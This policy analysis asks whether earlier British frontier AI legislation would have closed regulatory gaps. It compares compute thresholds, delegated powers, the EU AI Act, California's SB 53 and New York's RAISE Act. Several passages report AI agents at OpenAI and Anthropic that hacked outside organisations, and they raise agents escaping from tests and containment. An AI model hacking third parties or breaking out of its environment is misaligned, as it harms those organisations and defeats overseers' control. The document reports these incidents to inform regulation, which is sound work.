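The committee listed what Britain lacked in November 2026, but passing the narrow bill on time would not necessarily have provided all of it. The comparison below uses the bill ministers outlined in late 2024, with a duty to share models or test data, a statutory footing for AISI, and testing conditions no stricter than the voluntary ones.

| Gap the committee identified | Would the narrow bill have touched it? | Why |
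|---|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk thresholds | Probably not | Ministers planned to build on voluntary commitments that left companies to set their own thresholds |
| Statutory powers for access to models | Yes | This was the bill's main purpose, although a duty to share only test data would have left much of the gap open |
| Independent verification of safety claims | In part | AISI could have checked some claims by testing the models |
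| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Probably not | Kyle once wanted companies to report large training plans, but no published plan covered internal use |
| Safety evidence before release | In part | Companies would have handed over data or models without having to prove that a model was safe |
| Mandatory incident reporting | No | Ministers described a duty about testing |
| Power to stop development or deployment | Unknown, probably not | Ministers never said that anybody could block a release |
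| Safeguards for irreversible release | Hardly | AISI might have tested a downloadable model first, but the developer could still have released it |
| Liability and redress | No | The bill was about developers and the state, and gave injured people no new claims |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | Ministers' outlines did not mention employees |

The narrow bill would have addressed one gap directly and two in part. Access is a small part of the list but matters disproportionately, because evaluators cannot verify claims about a model they cannot examine. Even so, if Parliament had passed the bill in 2025, the committee would probably still have asked for another in 2026.

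The lack of an access duty reduced safety only if three conditions were met. A developer must have withheld a model or information that the law would have made it provide. AISI must have been able to find something important in it. The developer must have been willing to fix the model in response, or the government to prepare hospitals and other services. If any of these conditions was not met, the duty would have made little difference in that case. The committee's evidence is stronger on whether the missing duty could have reduced safety than on how often it did.

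### Promises without penalties

Critics distrust voluntary commitments because companies may abandon them once they become inconvenient. Suppose AISI wants three more weeks with a model and a competitor is about to launch. The developer loses sales if it waits and faces some embarrassment, but no fine, if it releases the model anyway. Over enough launches, some company will probably choose not to wait.

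As early as 2024, before Labour took office, the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before deployment (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). The former employees' evidence adds another difficulty. If contracts and money keep staff quiet, outsiders may never learn that a company has broken its word. Even OpenAI now wants mandatory requirements for frontier developers. TechRadar points out that rich companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their rivals, so OpenAI's support does not prove that the rules would be good.

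The argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't follow that a British law would have stopped a company from breaking its promise. A large developer might accept a modest fine as a cost of launching on time. Kyle's bill would have helped most if a company refused to take part, and much less if it handed over a model and then ignored AISI's advice.

### Lead time

Critics also say that ministers cannot produce a working law at the moment they need one. Officials have to consult, draft a bill and get it through Parliament, and then a regulator has to hire people and write codes. The Online Safety Act shows how long this can take. The government published its white paper in April 2019, and the Act became law in October 2023. The duties on illegal content took effect 17 months later, in March 2025, even though the regulator, Ofcom, already existed.

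If ministers introduced the business committee's bill in late 2027, Parliament took a year to pass it and the new regulator also needed 17 months, the first duties would apply in the spring of 2030. If ministers had introduced the same bill in early 2025, the duties would have applied in mid-2027. This is only an illustration, but it shows how waiting for one more session can leave a country without enforceable rules for years after ministers change their minds.

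The argument applies much less to the narrow bill. AISI already had staff, methods and contacts with the developers, so a duty to cooperate with it could have taken effect within months of the Act. A new regulator needs the long preparation, but the narrow bill, as ministers outlined it, would not have created one. Even while postponing a bill, ministers could have done much of that preparation by holding the consultation, costing a regulator and publishing a draft. They did not, and that was probably a more avoidable mistake than any single postponement.

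### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described a problem with governing technology that is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a society can change a technology fairly easily but does not know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested and people depend on the technology, so change has become slow and expensive.

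People who regret the delay usually stress the harm of acting late. An MP who had worked at Ofcom told colleagues that governments had held back from regulating the internet to support innovation, and that large companies had taken over most of it (Westminster Brief). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has a similar worry about foreign AI. Chinese developers increasingly release models that anybody can download, and because these are cheap and easy to adopt, they could spread through the British economy before any safeguards exist. A minister who wanted to restrict such a model in 2030 might find thousands of businesses relying on it.

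But the dilemma also supports waiting, because a government that acts early knows less about the technology's effects. By 2024, the industry was already past the early stage when control is easiest. Labour's manifesto already referred to a "handful of companies", so the chance to prevent concentration among developers may have passed before the election. OpenAI's support for mandatory rules in 2026 also suggests that companies had not become harder to regulate in the way Collingridge feared. That support may not survive a detailed bill, but parts of the industry have softened their resistance, at least in public.

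Collingridge himself advised choosing decisions whose mistakes are easy to discover and undo. For a British frontier AI law, that advice favours a short Act with delegated powers over a long code or an indefinite wait. His dilemma is therefore a better argument for the narrow bill than for the human rights committee's much larger one.

### Learning from a first law

The remaining argument is that officials learn how to regulate by enforcing a law. They can find out from a consultation what companies say they will do, but they need a legal duty in force to see how companies behave when they have to comply, which records they keep and whether a court will accept the evidence. On this view even a weak law would have been worth having, because ministers could have improved it after a year or two.

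Kanishka Narayan's example of the factory laws fits this argument rather well. The Acts of 1802 and 1819 left enforcement to local magistrates, and their failure helped show Parliament that it needed the inspectors it appointed in 1833. But Parliament took 31 years to learn this, which is far too long for a technology that changes every few months. A weak Act can delay a better one, because ministers can claim to have dealt with the problem and give parliamentary time to something else.

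Even without a law, AISI has learned a great deal about testing, but it could not learn how to enforce requirements. No British official has yet had to decide what to do when an American developer refuses a lawful demand for a model, or how much of AISI's evidence a regulator could publish in a dispute. Had the narrow bill been in force, officials could have faced those questions over something as limited as a late test report. Under the business committee's plan, they may first face them when deciding whether to suspend a service that British businesses already use.

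## Whether a law written in 2024 or 2025 would already be out of date

A law on frontier AI has to define which models or developers it covers, and technical change can make that definition out of date faster than any other part of the law. Legislators have four main options: count the calculations used to train a model, measure what the model can do, set a minimum for the developer's revenue or spending, or let a minister or regulator name the models or companies. Labour never publicly chose between them.

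### The lines other governments drew

Most governments that have set a threshold for which AI models to regulate have based it on training compute. A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will need from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, so it knows before it starts whether the law will apply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes compute thresholds as a way to pause dangerous development, defends compute as an indirect but objective measure and argues that tests for dangerous abilities can miss failures nobody has thought of.

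The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The European Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, describe such risks as specific to the most advanced models. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk.

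President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, above any model then known. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first model over the threshold, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), was xAI's Grok-3, released the following month. So no known model released while the order was in force crossed the threshold, although the order also covered training in progress.

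California's 2025 law, SB 53, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU chose a threshold that the leading models of 2023 had already reached, while the American thresholds were meant for the next generation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that a higher threshold is appealing because only a few companies can manage a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so the rules burden hardly anyone else.

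### How quickly a fixed line fills up

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Two years of growth at that rate give

2.1 × 10^25 × 5 × 5 ≈ 5 × 10^26

Epoch estimates that Grok-3, released almost exactly two years after GPT-4, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to what the trend predicted. At the same pace, the largest training run grows tenfold in about 17 months, so a government that raises its threshold tenfold delays the problem by only that long.

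When GPT-4 came out, it was the only model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 such models from 12 developers. Two of the 33 were also above 10^26 FLOP, though the figure for one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, is a speculative estimate. Only forecasts are available for later years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a 90 per cent range for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI gives a median forecast for the number above 10^26, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 80.

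| Line | March 2023 | Mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1 developer | 12 developers, 33 models | 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | None | 2 developers, 2 models | About 30 models by the start of 2027 |

The forecasts count models, and one developer can release several. The mid-2025 list averaged nearly three models per developer. At that ratio, 30 models above 10^26 would mean about 11 developers, and the lower threshold would cover between 40 and 110 developers by the end of 2028. These estimates are very rough, but they are well above the "handful of companies" in Labour's manifesto.

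By 2025, the lower threshold no longer matched that phrase. Epoch's 12 developers include the Saudi oil company Aramco and the start-up Inflection, which few people would have called frontier developers by then. The list omits DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025.

Nobody outside the companies knows the true figures. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator could ask the companies, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no government had an independent way to check the answers.

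As more developers cross a fixed threshold, the law still covers the leading ones and begins to cover smaller ones. This adds paperwork for the smaller companies and work for the regulator, but it hardly weakens safety.

### What training compute no longer measures

It is worse for safety if a developer can build a highly capable model below the threshold. That became easier from about September 2024, when developers found a way to get much more from the last stage of training. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In the last, reinforcement learning, it attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever worked.

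Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it, but with the new methods they could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch's example, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while refining it still costs $2 million.

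Epoch concludes that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks. Epoch roughly estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is about right, a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have covered either model. It would also have excluded most of their rivals, because most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The EU's lower threshold covered these models.

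This is a good argument for waiting in 2024. If Kyle's officials had copied the American figure into a bill that summer, a change in training methods that they could hardly have foreseen would have undermined it within months. But the damage might not have lasted. Developers were increasing the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold every four months, so Epoch expected reinforcement learning to soon account for a large part of total training compute, and thought GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. A threshold of 10^26 may have been too high in 2025 but more useful a year or two later.

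It is hard to check. In September 2026 the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 for the biggest models of 2026, but the companies have published nothing that would confirm it. More compute doesn't guarantee a better model in any case. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

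Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it attempt a problem many times or reason at length before it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does more computation at run time. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a law that counts only training computation could treat two equally dangerous models quite differently.

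Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model learns many of the same abilities with a fraction of the compute. Epoch asks whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total, and the answer could determine whether the law applies.

Other companies also catch up while staying below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* warned that any frontier ability would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put models that anybody can download only six to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. A law limited to the frontier would therefore control a given ability for only about half a year, though that would still give AISI time to warn others.

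### Other ways to decide who is covered

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that regulators favour thresholds based on compute, revenue and spending, and warns against tying the rules specifically to pre-training. One fix is to set the threshold relative to the largest model of the day. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture about 15 a year, and that this number would stay fairly steady. But a developer could not tell whether its next model was covered without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, which they keep secret.

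Capability is closer to what the law is meant to control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger security. But if a law used such thresholds, someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law required it to be tested. Capability therefore probably works better as a second stage, after a measure that is easier to apply has picked out the candidates. Ansari similarly would keep compute as a first filter and follow it with controls on how companies run their models. Of the 20 such controls he examined, 15 use technology that is already on sale, but none was adequate against a state determined to get round it.

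A threshold based on total spending would cover experiments, which a count of the final training run leaves out. Experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Epoch estimates from projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the training run for its flagship model, GPT-5, was smaller than its predecessor's. Total spending would have shown the company growing. Revenue is easier to audit, but a revenue threshold would miss a rich laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

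The Tony Blair Institute recommended a composite of several measures, updated over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similarly modest position, arguing that risk varies continuously while a threshold divides it at a single point, and that legislators have to compromise between what they would like to measure and what they can.

Britain already has a precedent for naming companies directly. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the competition regulator can designate very large technology firms and then impose requirements on them. The regulator took about nine months to designate Google's search business. That is slow for AI, but the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all gave evidence to MPs in October 2026, and all four would have been on any sensible list in 2024.

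### Speed raises both costs

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI found the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to under five months, and it said the strongest models released since were improving even faster.

METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level the strongest models had already reached. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, so a law that relied on it would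 have needed a new test after little more than a year.

Suppose ministers had set a threshold three doublings above the length of task that the best model of the day could complete. At AISI's slower rate, a doubling every eight months, models would reach it in two years. At the faster rate, a doubling every five months, they would reach it in 15 months. This supports the argument that rules age too quickly, but models improve at the same rate without rules. Over the 28 months from the King's Speech of July 2024 to November 2026, the length of task AI can complete grows about 11-fold at the slower rate and nearly 50-fold at the faster one. Throughout that period, AISI could test the models only if their developers agreed.

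Harm doesn't rise in step with task length. Epoch AI polled American adults and found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro. The poll covered individuals in another country and ended two months earlier, and the British count may partly reflect greater willingness to report. Neither is a good measure of how much harm the law's absence caused, though the British figures are more worrying.

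Fast progress in AI is a reason to delay legislation only if a bad rule is hard to replace. Otherwise, a government can legislate now and correct the details later. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether the law would include delegated powers, which let ministers change detailed rules without a new Act of Parliament.

### Delegated powers and skeleton bills

Ministers would use delegated powers to set the threshold in regulations, which MPs and peers can accept or reject but can almost never amend. The Commons last rejected regulations in 1979. The Lords committee on delegated powers objected in *Democracy Denied?* (2021) to skeleton bills, which leave most of their substance to regulations, and wanted governments to use them only in exceptional circumstances.

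The objection is serious for AI. If the bill contained only a power for ministers to place requirements on developers of powerful models, MPs would be voting without knowing whether it covered five companies or 50, or whether a minister could block a release, and investors would not know either. Still, Parliament does pass bills of this kind. In July 2025 it approved the Product Regulation and Metrology Act, which the same committee had criticised as skeletal. Peers would probably have demanded changes to a skeletal AI bill, but the government had the votes to pass it.

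A power to update a rule also has no effect until someone uses it. The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new Act, and by October 2025 its research arm had published six studies on regulating these models, including one on compute thresholds (MLex (2025), in *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*). In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities (LexisNexis (2026), in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*) and gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). Two months later it still had not committed to a new figure, though experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to cross the existing threshold (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model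 providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

Britain's Online Safety Act moved delay from Parliament to the department and the regulator by leaving ministers to decide how large a platform must be before the strictest duties apply. Ministers set the thresholds in February 2025, 16 months after the Act became law. The charity that runs Wikipedia then challenged the thresholds in the High Court and lost.

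Better drafting would deal with part of this problem. The Act could state the duties, the maximum penalties and the factors ministers must weigh when they choose a threshold. It could also require both Houses to approve each change, and require ministers to publish AISI's advice on the threshold every year and explain any decision not to follow it. Parliament would then know what it was voting for, but a minister could still delay acting on the advice year after year by explaining that the time was not right.

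### Duties that would have lasted

Some duties would need far less updating than the threshold, generally those that don't require the drafter to describe the technology. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. He asks whether a company would break the ban by using a coding agent to tidy up its training software, and doubts that anybody could enforce the ban without a clear answer. Pass marks on a named test and a list of approved security measures would age just as badly.

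Lorica, who is generally sceptical of new regulation, finds it easier to support incident reporting, access for independent evaluators and protection for staff who raise concerns. None of these depends much on how a model works. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, whatever software the attacker used. A reporting duty for AI developers would need a broad definition of an incident, because a list drawn up in 2024 might have covered misuse by customers but left out agents that escape from tests. The Tony Blair Institute had told ministers to include incident reporting in September 2024, so the idea was available when officials were drafting.

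Whistleblower protection has the best record of staying up to date. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reveal a danger to health or safety, and because it describes the danger rather than the technology, it can apply to AI without amendment. But as British employment law, it does little for a researcher in San Francisco.

A requirement to give AISI access to models would be partly out of date. A duty to let AISI examine a developer's most capable model needs no compute threshold once the law has identified the developer. But drafters in 2024 would probably have made public release the deadline for access, which leaves out internal use. They would also have had to define access. The Blair Institute pointed out that some tests need more than ordinary customer access and may require the model's internal parameters or training data.

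Access was the only duty of this kind in the narrow bill that ministers outlined. It would probably still have been useful in 2026 if officials had left the list of developers to be set by regulations, as the institute advised. The problem of internal use was harder to foresee, although Kyle's earlier plan to make companies report large training runs would have given AISI some warning of it.

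## What happened where frontier AI laws were passed

While British ministers were postponing their bill, the European Union and three American states passed laws on frontier AI. Those laws are the closest thing to a test of early legislation, but the test has been short. California's law took effect in January 2026, the EU's regulator could not penalise breaches of its rules on AI models until August 2026, and New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

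### The two halves of the EU's AI Act

People in Britain who want to wait often point to the troubles of the EU's 2024 AI Act. Most of these arose in the half of the Act that deals with how organisations use AI. Software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan counts as "high-risk", and the companies that sell it must manage its risks, keep records and make sure humans can oversee it. Legislators left much of the technical detail to Europe's standards bodies, which fell badly behind, so companies were approaching an August 2026 deadline without knowing how to comply.

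The EU responded with amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus also tightened the Act in one respect, with a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

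The other half of the Act covers companies that build general-purpose models, including the few that Labour wanted to regulate, and it took effect on schedule. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Every provider must document its model, give information to regulators and to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

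Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. According to Help Net Security, the Commission's list of harms includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

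Those duties leave unclear how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing and following the Code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must satisfy the Commission in some other way. The Code was late too. The Commission published it in July 2025, about two months after it was due and three weeks before the duties began.

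Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the Code. She adds that "X", presumably Elon Musk's AI company xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, and that Meta did not sign at all. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) explains that, by signing, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The leading Western developers other than Meta therefore accepted the safety and security chapter, the part of the Code closest to Labour's narrow bill.

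### What the Commission has done with its powers

Just before enforcement began, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The office can demand documents, interview a company's staff and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can fine a developer with inadequate safeguards up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* from the Swiss financial site cash.ch. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU.

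The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says the office had been very cooperative until then. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks about compliance.

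That second set suggests that many companies did little about the duty while nobody could enforce it. Some may have had an excuse, because the Act gives companies until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews). A purely voluntary body such as AISI has no equivalent formal request to fall back on. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office was asking, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot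 break out of.

In November, nearly four months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, reports that the Commission went back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. The newsletter also describes an open letter from campaigners, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They complain that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations.

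The companies have reported incidents unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission about their agents' hacks before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry, and independent researchers revealed it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not make clear how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

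Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the systemic-risk duties run from the start of the main training run until the developer retires the model. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that many of its terms depend on a company placing something on the market. An agent that escapes from a test may do damage before that happens.

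The EU has had worse access to models than Britain. By May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model and still had no access, while AISI had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission could not yet enforce the Act, so this is not a fair test of legal powers. It does show that passing a law doesn't quickly get a regulator access to a model if the regulator lacks working relationships and technical staff.

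### Does Europe's trouble justify Britain's delay?

The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules is good evidence for delaying a broad law. A law for every employer, bank and hospital that uses AI needs a lot of technical detail, and the EU set a date for its rules before anyone had written that detail. The AI Bill that Parliament's human rights committee wants, with its risk categories and duties along the supply chain, could easily run into the same problem. A British minister in 2025 had a sound reason to doubt that officials could produce such a bill quickly.

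The Omnibus postponement is much weaker evidence for waiting on the narrow bill, because it concerned the rules for high-risk systems. A duty on a few developers to let AISI test their models does not require a technical standard for recruitment software, and the closest European equivalent to that duty began on time.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have also had problems, but a longer delay would not have solved most of them. The rules are unclear about serious incidents and unreleased models because of how they were drafted. British officials could avoid this by defining a reportable incident and including models that a developer is testing or using internally. Being able to learn this from the EU is a real benefit of having waited, but the lesson became clear only in the summer of 2026, so it cannot be why ministers put the bill off in 2024 and 2025.

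Staffing is also less of a problem for Britain than for the EU. The New Indian Express puts the AI Office at around 125 people, and both Benifei and an academic critic think it needs more. AISI already has a large technical staff, and it would have had far fewer companies to deal with under the narrow bill.

Europe's timetable is still a reason for caution about what an early British law would have achieved. Even the half of the Act that kept to schedule took two years to go from law to enforcement, and by the end of November 2026 it had produced mainly correspondence. An EU official admitted to AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers on American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Britain depends on it too, and its smaller market gives it less leverage over those firms.

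### The American state laws

California also postponed a frontier AI law, but used the delay to develop a different approach. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was stricter than the law he later signed and was opposed by much of the technology industry. He convened a group of academics and other experts, which recommended an approach called "trust but verify", according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state would have ways to check them. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. British ministers postponed their own bill three times in those twelve months without publishing a consultation.

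SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. Before they release a new model, they must publish a report on its abilities, its limits and the results of safety assessments. Every three months, they must also send California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, a requirement the British plans left out.

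Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to the same office. Developers must also give staff an internal channel for raising safety concerns, and employees can sue if they face retaliation for disclosing a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from the larger companies for failing to publish or report what the law requires, or for making materially false statements about their compliance.

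SB 53 sets a high bar for catastrophe. La Nación describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model kills or seriously injures 50 or more people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through means such as weapons, autonomous cyber attacks or escape from human control. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now calls the narrowing a mistake.

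SB 53 also left out the audits by outside experts in SB 1047, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By September 2026 Newsom had signed another law that lays a foundation for independent safety checks on AI systems, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, which cites Politico. California therefore passed a modest law, found gaps in it and started filling them within a year.

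New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened, and it creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

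| | EU rules for systemic-risk models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

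The EU's fines can be much larger than California's. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could owe the EU €600 million. California's $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies for the extra duties, and a much smaller share for the market leaders. SB 53 therefore relies mainly on publicity and on companies' reluctance to lie in documents that prosecutors can use against them.

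### Cost, compliance and safety

The state laws and the European rules have not obviously stopped developers from building better models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a detailed guide to implementing SB 53, describes "striking advances" by AI in mathematics, coding and other areas in the year after the law passed. That is enough to reject the most alarming predictions, but a law can be expensive without stopping progress.

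Researchers can compare large developers' revenue, model releases and investment before and after each law took effect, but it is hard to work out what would have happened without the law. Spending on AI has grown so fast that a company's accounts could show strong growth even if a law had reduced that growth by a tenth.

A better measure for the EU would be the gap between a model's American and European launch dates, since the developer and the model are the same and mainly the rules differ. But the AI Act is only one of those rules. In July 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment, but its dispute with European regulators was mostly about data protection. The same comparison can't be made for California, because SB 53 binds a developer wherever its customers live.

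OpenAI's behaviour suggests that disclosure duties are not a heavy burden on AI companies. It opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, but in August 2026 it asked the state to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI was under investigation for such an incident, which gave it reasons to look cooperative, but it would probably not have asked to extend a law that was seriously damaging its business.

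There is very little evidence on whether these laws improved safety. They did not prevent OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents from attacking outside organisations. SB 53 was in force at the time, and the EU's duties already applied, though the Commission could not yet enforce them. The laws may have prevented other incidents, but there is no way to count those. Wiener said in February 2026 that a month was too soon to judge SB 53, and eleven months is still too short to tell much about a law aimed at rare catastrophes.

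So far the laws have produced information, and outsiders cannot easily tell what regulators do with it. As proof that the AI Act works, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it had already forced companies to hand over information, but he declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express. The AI Office has not publicly reported using this information to make a developer change a model.

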